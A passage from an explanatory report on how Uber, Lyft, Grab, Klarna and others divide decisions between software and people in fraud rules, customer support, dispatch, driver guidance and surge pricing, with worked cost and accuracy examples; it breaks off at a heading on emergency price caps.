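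She should also ask how certain the 240 bad orders are. If customers later pay for 30 of them, the true precision is 84% and the rule should have failed the test. The choice of action matters too, because asking a customer to confirm that the card is theirs does much less harm than banning them. The rule also needs an end date. Uber wrote that RADAR's rules were generally short-lived, and that broader rules and models eventually covered the same patterns.

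Newer rule engines give analysts more evidence before they launch a rule. *Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026) describes the one at DoorDash, an American delivery company. Staff can test a new rule on past orders, then run it in "shadow mode" on live orders without affecting customers. They can also try different versions on separate groups of customers before applying one to everybody.

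According to Jiang and Upadhyaya, a team can create a rule, check it in shadow mode and launch it within minutes. That is enough time to see how many orders the rule matches, but usually not which of them are fraudulent, because disputes take days or weeks. Older orders replayed against the rule have confirmed outcomes, but they may include few examples of a new attack.

### Why Uber kept the analyst

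Uber required human approval mainly because even a small mistake, according to its engineers, could lead to incorrect action against thousands of users. Approving a bad rule can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one customer's order, because the rule repeats the error until somebody notices.

Uber also argued that trained models are good at catching past kinds of fraud but can't stop new ones. This argument has become weaker. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested a large language model on nine weeks of real payments. Two of the researchers worked at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The model compared each payment with the customer's recent history, and a set of rules adjusted its borderline decisions. In the eighth week, fraudsters launched a coordinated attack with many small payments. The new system had received no confirmed examples of the attack, but it caught 34.5 percentage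 points more of it than a conventional model that blocked the same number of payments. Retraining the conventional model every month raised its share by only 10.2 points. Over the whole nine weeks, however, the new system's advantage over the retrained model was not statistically significant.

The last reason was that rules are easier to explain. Anyone at Uber can read a rule about prepaid cards and new accounts and trace which orders it stopped, which is harder with a model that combines hundreds of signals into one score. But a readable rule mainly helps the company's staff. In the Amsterdam appeal, Uber objected to showing drivers the details of its fraud detection.

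Approving rules is also far cheaper than reviewing orders. Suppose the narrow rule in the example matches 250 orders a week for four weeks and its precision stays at 96%. At the €3 per review assumed earlier, reviewing all 1,000 orders would cost €3,000. If reviewers caught 60% of the 40 good orders, each rescued order would cost €125, which is hard to justify when the harm is a refused dinner order. An hour of an analyst's time on the rule would cost much less. Reviewing each order could be worth the cost if the rule also banned customers or took drivers offline, because each error would then do more harm.

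### What the analyst doesn't see

When an analyst approves a rule, the people it will affect may not have placed their orders yet. She can study groups, such as students with prepaid cards, but the approval step gives no individual student a chance to explain.

The errors also become harder to find after launch. If Uber lets a fraudulent order through, the missing payment eventually reveals the error. A good order that a rule rejects produces no payment and no dispute, so it looks the same in the data as a fraud that the rule prevented. Tan and colleagues designed their system around this problem, and estimate its wrongful blocks from similar payments that it allowed. A company could also let a small random share of matching orders through and see how many customers pay. It would lose some money to fraud, but it would measure the false positives directly.

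RADAR's prioritisation had the same weakness. It ranked attacks by the money Uber would lose, so a rule that turned away hundreds of honest customers would not have triggered an alert. Uber wrote that it monitored each rule for relevance, but it published no false positive rates.

Uber also didn't say how many proposed rules the analysts rejected or changed. Its description of their role is inconsistent. In one passage, they approve a rule "as needed", which suggests that some rules went live without approval. In another, they review the rules and actions before launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the analysts improved on the precision test or mostly confirmed its results. Uber could have found out by running the rejected rules in Evaluate mode. If the rejected rules would have stopped no more good orders than the approved ones, the analysts' judgment added little.

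Some companies let the customer respond to the software instead. When Uber receives enough early fraud alerts about a rider, its rule engine can require the rider to confirm two small, random amounts that it has temporarily reserved on the card. A rider who can see the card's transactions passes without an employee's involvement. However, the check tests only for that access, so it might fail an honest rider who is using a relative's card.

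The British bank Monzo considers the customer's circumstances in its decision, but it uses software to examine them. Monzo's *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime* describes how the bank interrupts a risky payment and has the customer complete a short questionnaire and provide evidence. A language model then reviews the answers.

### Risk Entity Watch and the review of individual accounts

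*Risk Entity Watch* (Settles, Zelvenskiy and Noru, 2023) describes an Uber system that looks for unusual riders, drivers, payment methods and other "entities", whereas RADAR looked for unusual losses. The system compares each entity with its own past and with other entities, so it needs no confirmed examples of fraud. An Uber agent then reviews each flag, instead of approving a rule, before deciding whether to act on the account.

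Being unusual is weak evidence of fraud. One rider can travel a thousand times as far in a year as another, and both may be honest. The agents therefore asked for explanations of the flags. Uber's method, HAIFA, sorts the values of each feature into narrow ranges and counts the observations in each range. If an account has used 30 payment cards in a week and almost no other account has, the agent sees the number of cards listed as a reason for the flag.

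Uber set the cut-off so that every flagged account has at least one such reason, so even a mistaken flag has an explanation. For Petra's account, the agent might see "two devices online", which is true and unusual but leaves open whether she lent out her account or broke her phone. Settles and colleagues don't say how often agents contacted the person concerned or dismissed a flag.

Each flag in this design takes a person's time, so the workload grows with the number of flags. But the agent can examine one person's history, which an analyst approving a rule can't do for everyone the rule will affect. This design is therefore better suited to decisions about whole accounts than about single orders.

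Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the United States, gives a similar example. If a driver's location suddenly jumps across a city, software may flag the driver for faking the GPS signal. A review team receives an explanation of the flag and decides whether to restrict the account, and the driver can then submit evidence. But the report's general promise about deactivations is looser, offering human involvement "at every stage", from design to oversight to the assessment of every review request. Uber could keep that promise even if software blocked a driver under a rule that people had designed and nobody looked at the case unless the driver requested a review.

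### AI agents in the analyst's job

Tan and colleagues also automated the search for rules, which FP-Growth did in RADAR, and made human approval optional. Once a week, a language model analyzes confirmed mistakes and suggests features and amounts that might separate fraud from good payments. An ordinary program combines these into candidate rules and tests them on past payments.

The test's main measure is a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of a rule's precision that accounts for the amount of evidence. If 240 of the 250 payments that match a rule are fraudulent, the observed precision is 96% and the bound is 94.6%. If 24 of 25 are fraudulent, the observed precision is still 96%, but the bound is only 90.0%. A new rule's bound must exceed the existing system's precision by a set margin.

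With the same test in place, Tan and colleagues compared rules from the language model with rules from FP-Growth, measuring both against a conventional fraud model. The language model's rules raised the share of fraudulent money caught by 11.7 percentage points. The FP-Growth rules raised it by 4.3 points when FP-Growth used features that the language model had selected, and lowered it by 2.3 points when FP-Growth had to use all the raw data.

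In a version without the test, the language model wrote its lessons as free text and applied them the following week. Depending on the model, this version blocked between 15% and 41% of payments, although only 5% were fraudulent. With the test, the system blocked between 4.6% and 6.4%. A statistical check can prevent some of the overly broad rules that Uber relied on analysts to stop. It would not have accounted for the start of term, because that information was not in the payment data.

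Uber plans to use AI in similar work. *Head of EMEA Risk Operations* (2026), an Uber job advertisement from June, is for a manager who will introduce AI tools that summarise cases, recommend rules and prioritise investigations across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, while keeping "appropriate human oversight where required".

Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, uses an AI agent to investigate individual cases of account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of somebody's account. Staff write the investigation procedure as a tree of steps that specifies which data to retrieve and the criteria for each decision. The agent follows the tree, queries the databases and produces a report with a decision. People set the procedure in advance, much as Uber's analysts approve rules, but the agent also does the reading that a human investigator would do.

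Grab reports that the agent cut the time per case from 22 minutes to three and automated 87% of cases. Grab engineers write that the underlying framework can pause for a person to step in and that it logs every run.

Grab also claims a "zero-error rate", but doesn't explain how it checked the decisions or how many. If staff had examined 100 cases and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If they had counted only complaints, they would have missed any errors that customers didn't report. Such gaps are common in this field. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 publications on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None gave clear figures for the time or cost per decision, or showed whether the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy.

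## Customer support: from suggestions for human agents to automated answers

Customer support starts with the customer's explanation, whereas a fraud rule takes effect before the customer has explained anything. The company then has to work out what went wrong and how to respond. In 2018, when Uber described its Customer Obsession Ticket Assistant (COTA), it was receiving hundreds of thousands of support requests every day. COTA suggested answers and a human agent chose one. By 2026, Uber was letting an AI agent settle some fare disputes by itself.

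### How COTA ranked the answers

Uber's support agents used to search through thousands of issue types to classify a ticket, then choose from thousands of possible solutions. Zheng, Wang and Molino (2018), in *COTA*, describe how Uber shortened this search with software that combined the customer's message with trip data to suggest the three most likely issue types and the three most likely solutions. The agent chose from these suggestions and resolved the ticket.

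An agent therefore had to choose the answer to every ticket. Zheng and colleagues write that COTA enabled quick resolution of more than 90% of incoming tickets, but that figure is not an automation rate.

The first version turned each message into a list of its words, ignoring their order, and gave more weight to words that were rare in other tickets. It condensed these lists into about 200 topics, such as refunds or ratings. For each possible reply, it built a topic profile from the past tickets that agents had answered with that reply. It then measured how similar a new ticket, t, was to each profile, p, using the cosine of the angle between them:

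**similarity = (t · p) / (|t| × |p|)**

In an invented example with only two topics, a ticket scores 3 for cancellations and 1 for lost items. A reply about cancellation fees has the profile (2, 0), and a reply about lost property has the profile (0, 2). The ticket's similarity is 0.95 to the first reply and 0.32 to the second, so the reply about fees fits better.

A second model, which averaged the results of many decision trees, used these similarities and the trip data to score each pairing of ticket and reply. COTA then ranked the replies by score. The paper *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) compares this ranking method with a conventional classifier that chose directly among all the replies. The ranking method's first choice was correct for 47.5% of tickets, compared with 36.7% for the classifier. The paper attributes much of the gain to the wording of the reply templates, which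 the ranking method could compare with the ticket.

The second version used deep learning, so Uber's engineers no longer had to design the similarity measures by hand. It processed the message in runs of two to five words and combined the result with the trip data. It also predicted the issue type one level at a time, for example from "Driver" to "Trips" and eventually to "Driver Cancelled". If the last step was wrong, the agent was often only one click from the right type. Using the predicted type to help choose the reply also raised the share of tickets with both correct from 40% to 53%.

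| Test on past tickets | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct issue type ranked first | 49% | 66% |
| Correct issue type in the top three | 67% | 73% |
| Correct reply ranked first | 48% | 55% |
| Correct reply in the top three | 72% | 75% |

Even in the second version, the three suggestions agents saw did not include the correct reply for one ticket in four. Because agents saw three suggestions in both versions, they gained less from the new model than its scores for ranking the correct reply first would suggest.

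"Correct" here means the option that an agent had chosen in the past. If agents often made the same mistake, the test counted it as the right answer. Suggestions can also influence the choices that later models learn from. In his lecture slides *Real-world ML use cases*, Molino describes this loop in Uber's restaurant recommendations, where the items on display affect what people order. A support agent with automation bias would create the same problem by accepting the first suggestion too readily.

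### What the live tests found

Uber tested the first version with thousands of agents who handled tickets in English. It gave the suggestions to a randomly chosen group, while the others kept the old screen. Average handling time fell by about 10%, and customer satisfaction often rose by a few percentage points.

Uber tested the second version by randomly splitting tickets into two groups. It used the old model for both groups for a week, which confirmed that they were comparable, and then switched one group to the new model for about a month. That group's handling time was 6.6% lower, and satisfaction rose slightly, according to *Scaling Uber's Customer Support Ticket Assistant (COTA) System with Deep Learning* (Somasundaram, Hermann and Williams, 2018).

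Uber's figures for the saving from the first version differ slightly. Zheng and colleagues give it as "over 10 percent" in one passage and "about 10 percent" in another. Molino's more recent slides give about 8%, with a further 7% (probably the 6.6% rounded up) from the second version and more than 15% overall. Molino doesn't explain the 8%, but Uber ran several tests of the first version, so it may come from a different test or a later analysis.

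The disagreement makes little difference to the total time saved. The second cut applies to the time left after the first, so cuts of 8% and 7% leave 0.92 × 0.93, or 85.6%, of the original time, a saving of 14.4%. Cuts of 10% and 6.6% would save 15.9%. Either way, the agent saves about a minute and a half on a ticket that once took ten minutes.

This is the agent's working time, although Uber also calls it "resolution time". A customer whose ticket waits in a queue for a day won't notice a saving of 90 seconds unless it also shortens the queue. Zheng and colleagues put Uber's gain at tens of millions of dollars a year.

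Molino also reports that the second version was 20–30% more accurate in live tests. These are relative increases, so a rise from 50% to 62.5% would count as a 25% increase. In the tests on past tickets, the relative increase was 34% for issue types and 15% for replies.

How much time such tools save depends on how slow the work was before. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company once needed ten minutes and about 15 screens to issue a discount code. Now the adviser types a request. Much of that saving may come from replacing a clumsy set of screens, whereas COTA changed only the search for types and replies.

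### How accuracy limits automation

COTA could also have answered some tickets without an agent. To decide which, a company can take past tickets with known answers and sort them by the model's confidence. It starts with the most confident predictions and works down until the share of correct ones falls to the level it requires. The model's confidence at that point becomes the threshold for answering new tickets automatically.

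Molino gives two points on this curve. Software could handle 10% of tickets if Uber required 95% accuracy, or 20% if it accepted 90%. He doesn't say that Uber used either setting. The table applies both settings to 10,000 tickets. It also includes full automation, based on the 53% of tickets for which the second version got both the type and the reply right.

| Setting | Software answers | Wrong answers from software | Agents answer |
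|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accuracy | 1,000 | 50 | 9,000 |
| 90% accuracy | 2,000 | 200 | 8,000 |
| No threshold | 10,000 | About 4,700 | 0 |

Moving from 95% to 90% accuracy doubles the coverage but quadruples the errors. The first 1,000 tickets are the same in both settings, so the additional 1,000 account for 150 of the 200 errors, which makes their accuracy only 85%. A manager who looks only at the 90% average could easily miss this.

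Suppose an agent costs €2 per ticket. Automating the additional 1,000 tickets saves €2,000 and produces 150 wrong answers, so it pays if a wrong answer does less than about €13 of harm. If agents would have answered 50 of those tickets wrongly, automation adds only 100 errors and the break-even harm rises to €20 per additional error.

The right threshold therefore depends on the subject of the ticket. Somasundaram and colleagues considered automating only requests for fixed information, such as how to change a profile picture. They estimated that these made up no more than a few percent of tickets. A wrong answer to such a question is a nuisance, but the customer will probably notice it and write again.

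A threshold can also become outdated. During the month-long test of the second version, Uber deliberately didn't retrain the models, and their accuracy declined. Molino explains that some complaints become rarer as engineers fix bugs, while new products lead to new kinds of complaints. Uber retrained COTA when its performance fell 8% below its original level, using only the latest month and a half of tickets because older data made the model worse.

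That margin was tolerable while agents chose every answer, but it would be too wide for automated replies. A relative drop of 8% from 95% accuracy would leave about 87%, so the software would give 126 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 50.

Automation also makes the decline harder to detect, because agents no longer choose answers that the company can compare with the model's. The random checks that Deng proposed for fraud teams would reveal it. If the model's accuracy were 95%, checking a random sample of 400 automated replies would estimate it to within about two percentage points.

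### How far companies have automated support

COTA could only choose among replies that people had written. Newer systems use large language models, which can write an answer, look up records and carry out a transaction. Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses mapping and GPS tools to reconstruct a trip, investigate the route and resolve "eligible" fare disputes from start to finish. The agent works in English-speaking markets. Uber doesn't say which disputes are eligible or what share of them the agent resolves.

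Uber is still building a more general system, an autonomous support agent. Its October job advertisement for an engineer to develop the agent, *Staff ML Engineer, Generative AI* (2026), describes the work as "still at an early stage". The engineer will set up tests in which a language model grades the answers and people check the grading. People would then evaluate the system without reading each reply before it goes out. Current models could probably handle far more tickets than COTA at the same accuracy, but Uber has published no newer coverage figures.

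Klarna, a Swedish payments company, automated support earlier and published more figures. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, which is an estimate of workload, not layoffs. It also said that customer satisfaction matched that of human agents, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

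In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant for most conversations, and later that year said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents.

Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, uses an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude model. In February 2025, Lyft and Anthropic said it had reduced the average time to resolve a request by 87%. The assistant passes more complex cases to human specialists.

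Averages like these can make software look faster than it is when it handles the easier cases. Suppose human agents spend five minutes on each of 80 easy cases and 35 minutes on each of 20 hard ones, an average of 11 minutes. Software then takes over the easy cases and finishes each in two minutes. The company could report a fall from 11 minutes to two, although it saved only three minutes per easy case. The average over all 100 cases is 8.6 minutes. The human agents' average rises from 11 minutes to 35, even though they work as fast as before.

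Job cuts are also weak evidence of how much software can do. In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer service operations and said it wanted to simplify the organisation and "embrace AI". The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to 'embrace' AI* (2026) quotes a memo in which division head Megha Yethadka wrote, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes." This suggests Uber reorganised partly to prepare for automation. Uber doesn't publish the size of the team, so the number of jobs cut is unknown.

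Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in August that support was a clear example of how AI could raise efficiency without lowering quality. He said the savings from that quarter's job cuts, which also affected other teams, were modest. Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive (2026) that the support cuts looked more like restructuring for future success with AI than a result of success already achieved.

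### How a case reaches a person

A case can be escalated to a human agent when the software's confidence is low, when the case involves certain subjects, or when the customer asks for a person. Software can also escalate a case when the customer writes again about the same problem, because the first answer may have been wrong even if the software's confidence was high.

The case then has to reach someone who can solve it. Uber has used models to help decide where to send each ticket, and Somasundaram and colleagues planned to use COTA's predicted issue types to find an agent with the right expertise. A wrong prediction could send the customer to the wrong specialist, who would need an easy way to pass the ticket on. The agent also needs the earlier conversation and a record of any refund or other action the software has taken, so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

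A company can raise its automation rate by making human agents hard to reach. If a customer gives up after three unhelpful replies, the system may record the chat as resolved. Tracking repeat enquiries reveals some of these failures, so Klarna's 25% figure is more informative than a count of closed chats. But repeat enquiries don't include customers who stop trying. To find them, the company could ask a random sample of customers a week later whether their problem was solved. It could also publish how many people asked for a human, how many reached one and how long they waited.

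### Fare disputes and safety reports

A wrong answer about a fare is more serious than one about a profile picture, and it may affect two people. Suppose Petra, the fictional driver, had a passenger when her phone broke. The passenger complains that the fare was €12 too high. The AI agent retrieves the GPS trace, which stops halfway, and a mapping tool fills the gap with the shortest route, so the agent refunds the €12. In fact, Petra had to take a longer route because the police had closed a bridge. If the company takes the refund out of her pay, she loses money because of a conversation she wasn't part of.

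The software's confidence alone may not reveal this error, because the reconstructed route looks plausible. A rule could send any dispute with a gap in the GPS trace to a person, or have the software ask the driver before it deducts anything. The company could also pay small refunds itself, because investigating a €1 complaint costs more than the refund, but it would have to watch for customers who learn to complain after every trip.

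As in the salmon example, a review is worth paying for when the chance of error is greater than the review's cost divided by the harm of a mistake. The table assumes that an agent costs €2 per ticket and always answers correctly, and it uses invented figures for harm.

| Ticket | Harm of a wrong answer | A person should answer if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| How to change a profile picture | €4 | 50% |
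| Disputed fare | €25 | 8% |
| Report of a dangerous driver | €5,000 | 0.04% |

No one could show that a realistic support model's chance of error on a particular safety report was below 0.04%, so a person should handle every safety report. The software should identify which tickets are safety reports. This is difficult because a customer may write three sentences about an overcharge and mention only at the end that the driver had been drinking. A model could classify the ticket as a fare dispute with high confidence, and the wrong reply would count as just one of the 50 errors in the table above.

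Molino and colleagues found that COTA was much less accurate for rare issue types because it had fewer examples of them to learn from. Serious incidents are probably among these rare types, so COTA could be 95% accurate overall but far less accurate on the tickets that matter most. The company should therefore measure accuracy on safety reports separately.

It could also run a separate filter that sends a ticket to a person if there is even a small chance that it concerns safety. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 tickets report a serious incident, and the filter flags 500 tickets, including nine of those 10. At €2 each, reading all 500 costs €1,000, or about €111 per incident found. The extra cost is lower because agents would have read many of these tickets anyway. If flagged tickets are as likely as any others to be automated, the filter adds about 50 tickets to agents' work at 10% coverage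 and 400 at 80%.

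## Dispatch, driver positioning and prices: people who can override the software

Companies let software match riders with drivers because a ride request leaves little time for human review, and the best match depends on every other request and driver nearby. A customer who reports a dangerous driver, by contrast, can wait a few minutes for a human agent. People choose the matching software's goals in advance, and some platforms let drivers refuse a match. Software also sets prices, but staff can intervene in an emergency.

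### Why software makes every match

Every few seconds, Lyft's software gathers the unmatched requests and available drivers into a batch and assigns them together. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) show why with an example in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. Rider 1 requests a car at 6:00 pm, when Driver B is two minutes away and Driver A is three. A minute later, Rider 2, who is five minutes from B and ten from A, requests a car. If the software has already sent B to Rider 1, A has to make the ten-minute trip, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 would have taken eight.

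There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten riders with ten drivers. Lyft's software gives each possible pair of rider i and driver j a weight, w, and looks for the assignment with the highest total:

**maximise Σ wᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ**

Here a is 1 if the software matches the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and each rider and driver can appear in only one match.

A trip also moves the driver, which affects who can serve the next riders. In 2021 Lyft introduced weights that account for this. The software continuously estimates how much an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. Leaving aside cancellations and a discount for later earnings, the weight of a trip is:

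**fare + driver's value at the destination − driver's value at the start**

In Azagirre and colleagues' example, a driver in Oakland at 7 am has a value of $225. Suppose a $45 trip would take her to a place where her value is $200, and a $35 trip to a place where it is $230. Each trip's weight is its fare plus the change in her value, which gives $20 for the $45 trip and $40 for the $35 trip, so the software ranks the $35 trip higher. A human dispatcher who compared only the fares would choose the $45 trip.

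Lyft tested the new weights by switching them on and off for whole cities, because riders under the old and new methods would otherwise have shared the same drivers. With the new weights, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. These results are now five years old, and they compare two algorithms, not software with human dispatchers. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so a dispatcher who overrode a single match would find it hard to tell from what happened next whether the change had helped.

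The number of orders also rules out individual review. The Chinese delivery company Meituan handles more than 60 million orders a day, according to *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*. Reviewing each one for a second would take about 2,080 people working eight-hour shifts.

### Planners and local managers

Lyft's staff decide which outcomes the weights favor, such as short pickups or higher earnings for drivers, and which pairs the software may consider. They also chose a relatively simple method for estimating drivers' values because they thought deep learning was not transparent enough for such a critical system. Their decisions can also cause errors. An early version overlooked some details of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in "a nontrivial number of cases", according to Azagirre and colleagues.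 One correction to the design can fix thousands of later decisions, as with a fraud rule.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence or Augmented Intelligence*, studied how people and AI shared the work in an order-dispatching system and identified three modes of collaboration. The table applies these modes to ride-hailing, with illustrative examples that are not from the study.

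| Mode | How people and software share the work | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Each contributes something the other lacks | Staff learn why demand has jumped, and software calculates prices |
| Substitutability | Either could do the task | A dispatcher or a program picks a car for one rider |
| Modularity | Each handles a separate part | Planners choose the goals, and software makes the matches |

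Xu and colleagues conclude that AI should assist people and extend their abilities. That fits Lyft's planners, who can use the software to carry out a policy across a city. It fits individual matches less well, because the software makes those decisions itself.

Some platforms have put managers between the algorithm and the workers. In *Balancing the Bosses*, a case study of Meituan, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that human managers make up for the algorithm's opacity and inflexibility, while the algorithm limits managers' bias and responds in real time. A manager might, for instance, excuse a delivery delayed by a broken lift that the software had no data about, but might do this only for favourite couriers. The study also found that power imbalances and rigid algorithms can spread the benefits unevenly among workers.

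A manager can't correct every problem by changing individual assignments. One person interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian platforms, said workers often complain that newcomers receive more orders and better pay than experienced colleagues. If a platform's weights favour newcomers, the planners would have to change those weights to fix the problem.

### When drivers can refuse a trip

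A driver may refuse a trip for good reasons that the software can't detect. She may be tired, feel unsafe in the area or need to go home. Or she may be waiting for a lucrative airport trip. The platform records a refusal in either case.

*The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Singapore taxi company that showed each request to several nearby drivers, who could bid for it or ignore it. The researchers modelled how drivers and riders behaved, then simulated a system that assigned each trip to one driver. In the simulation, drivers' average earnings rose because they spent less time without passengers, and shorter waits attracted more riders.

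An invented example shows why a driver might misjudge this. If she waits 30 minutes for a €28 airport trip that takes 40 minutes, she earns €24 an hour. If she accepts €10 trips that take 20 minutes each, with four minutes between them, she earns €25 an hour. The airport trip feels better, but it earns her less per hour once she counts the wait. The Singapore company didn't make the switch during the study, so the gain depends on how well the model predicts people's behaviour. We also can't tell from higher earnings whether drivers had to accept trips that felt unsafe.

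For an experiment in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, Kyung recruited delivery riders through a large union in Asia and randomly placed them in three groups. The first had to take the orders the algorithm assigned, the second chose from a list it recommended, and the third worked without the algorithm. Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those with assigned orders but made more profit. They also reported feeling more autonomous and proficient than riders in either of the other groups.

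Kyung measured profit per distance travelled, which can rise while hourly earnings fall. A rider who makes €6 on a 3 km order in 20 minutes earns €2 per kilometre and €18 an hour. If she makes €7.50 over the same distance in 27 minutes, she earns €2.50 per kilometre but only €16.67 an hour. Riders who choose their orders may also leave the worse ones to others, which an analysis of individual riders can miss. The experiment is compatible with the Singapore simulation because choice could help the riders who have it and still make the whole market less efficient.

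A platform could also ask drivers for the missing information in advance. Adenuga and Hanrahan interviewed seven drivers for *Understanding Driver Agency in RideSharing* (2024) and designed an app around what the drivers wanted. One setting would find trips along a driver's route home. If the app offered a trip outside her preferences, it would explain why and pay extra. The driver would then have fewer trips to refuse, and the software could plan around her limits.

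### Why drivers ignore advice on where to go

Unlike a robotaxi, a human driver can decline the software's recommendation to move to another district. Brar, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* that most methods for positioning drivers assume every driver complies. Their alternative accounts for drivers' preferences and changing trust in the system.

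In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used detailed work records and surveys to study drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform when it introduced such recommendations. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice if it conflicted with their own experience at that place and time of day, or if other drivers were doing something else. More experienced drivers and those for whom the algorithm had worked well were less influenced by what other drivers did.

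A driver whose experience conflicts with the software's recommendation may have useful local knowledge, such as that passengers at a certain station wait on the far side of a barrier. The driver may also have had bad luck. Suppose drivers at an airport wait more than 40 minutes on 30% of Friday evenings. If 10,000 drivers each go there on three Fridays, about 270 of them will have a long wait every time. They will distrust a recommendation to return, although the platform's records of thousands of visits give a better estimate than their own three visits.

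Drivers who copy other drivers usually add less information than drivers who use their own judgment. If 20 drivers go to a stadium because they saw one colleague heading there, they are all acting on one person's judgment and will compete for the same passengers. Following the colleague might still make sense if the colleague knew that a match had ended early.

Drivers can also have a good reason to refuse when the software's forecast is right. *Algorithm Aversion* warns that recommendations designed to benefit the whole system can conflict with the driver's own interests. Suppose Petra, the fictional driver, would earn €15 over the next hour in the city centre and €13 in a suburb where no driver is available. If the centre has more drivers than it needs, the platform serves more riders if she moves to the suburb, but she earns €2 less. A bonus of slightly more than €2 would address her refusal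 better than a more accurate forecast.

A platform could find out which explanation applies by asking drivers why they decline and comparing their reasons with what happened. Reports of a blocked road should improve the next recommendation. If drivers often decline because of a bad evening months ago, the platform could show them how long other drivers recently waited.

### Advice that shows its uncertainty

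Drivers may lose trust in a forecast if they expect it to be right every time. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether showing the uncertainty helps. They gave 51 drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston a tool that recommended which hours to work. The drivers entered their availability and either a limit on their hours or an earnings target. The tool then selected hours using the average earnings of other drivers in the same city, on the same platforms, in August 2023.

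The researchers divided the drivers into four groups and showed each group the estimates in a different way. The ranges ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. The cautious version described what "a driver" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn. Drivers could use the tool for seven days and didn't have to follow it.

| Estimate shown | Trust before use (1–5) | Daily trust (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) |
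|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Weekly range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Weekly range, cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Ranges raised trust at first, but cautious wording removed that gain. Drivers who saw daily averages or cautiously worded ranges still relied on the tool more than those who saw only a weekly average. A driver counted as relying on the tool if she intended to use it at least as much the next day and completed the next day's survey, whether or not she worked the recommended hours. A driver who forgot the survey would therefore count as not relying on the tool. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished all seven days. With about 13 people per group and many comparisons, some of the differences could be due to chance.

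Drivers' experience of the estimates had a clearer effect. When they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted, they trusted it more and were more likely to keep using it. They reported earning about as much as predicted on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%.

Seven drivers explained their decisions in interviews. Two had information that was missing from the data. One delivered by bicycle and felt the tool didn't capture how this affected his earnings. The other stopped following the schedule on what she considered a slow day, which a tool built on the previous month's averages could not detect. A third driver lost trust in the tool because he found it hard to believe that anyone earned as little as the low end of its range. That figure came from other drivers' actual earnings, so it was probably based on better evidence than his doubt was.

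Every participant had the tool, so the study can't show whether following the schedule raised earnings. One driver said his earnings had risen by 20–30%, but he might have had a good week anyway.

### Surge pricing in Sydney and London

Surge pricing multiplies the normal fare when requests exceed the available cars. At a multiplier of 2.1, a £10 trip costs £21. The higher fare attracts drivers and leads some riders to wait or take the bus. As the shortage eases, the multiplier falls. A crowd leaving a concert and a crowd fleeing an attack can produce the same jump in requests, so a person has to identify why demand rose.

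In July 2014, after complaints about its prices during Hurricane Sandy, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap prices in emergencies. According to Fortune (2014), the agreement covered any "abnormal disruption of the market", including severe weather, war and a state of emergency declared by the governor. Uber planned a similar policy for the rest of the United States.

Uber had no such global policy when a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney in December 2014. GeekWire (2014) reported that riders saw prices of up to four times the normal level and a minimum fare of $100. Curran (2014) explains in *An Apology*, published by Uber, that surge pricing started automatically as more people requested rides. Uber didn't stop it immediately, which Curran calls "the wrong decision". The company later made rides out of the area free and refunded the higher fares.

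Uber was slow to find out about the attack around London Bridge on 3 June 2017. It suspended surge pricing at about 10:50 pm, nearly an hour after the attack began, according to John (2017), in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack*. The suspension first covered the area around the attack, then all of central London. Uber said it had acted as soon as it heard. Some users claimed that surge pricing continued past midnight, according to ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack*. Uber refunded rides from the affected area.

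Refunds help people who paid the higher fare, but not those who saw the price, closed the app and walked. A company that counts only the refunds it owes will therefore underestimate the harm of a slow response.

### How emergency caps work

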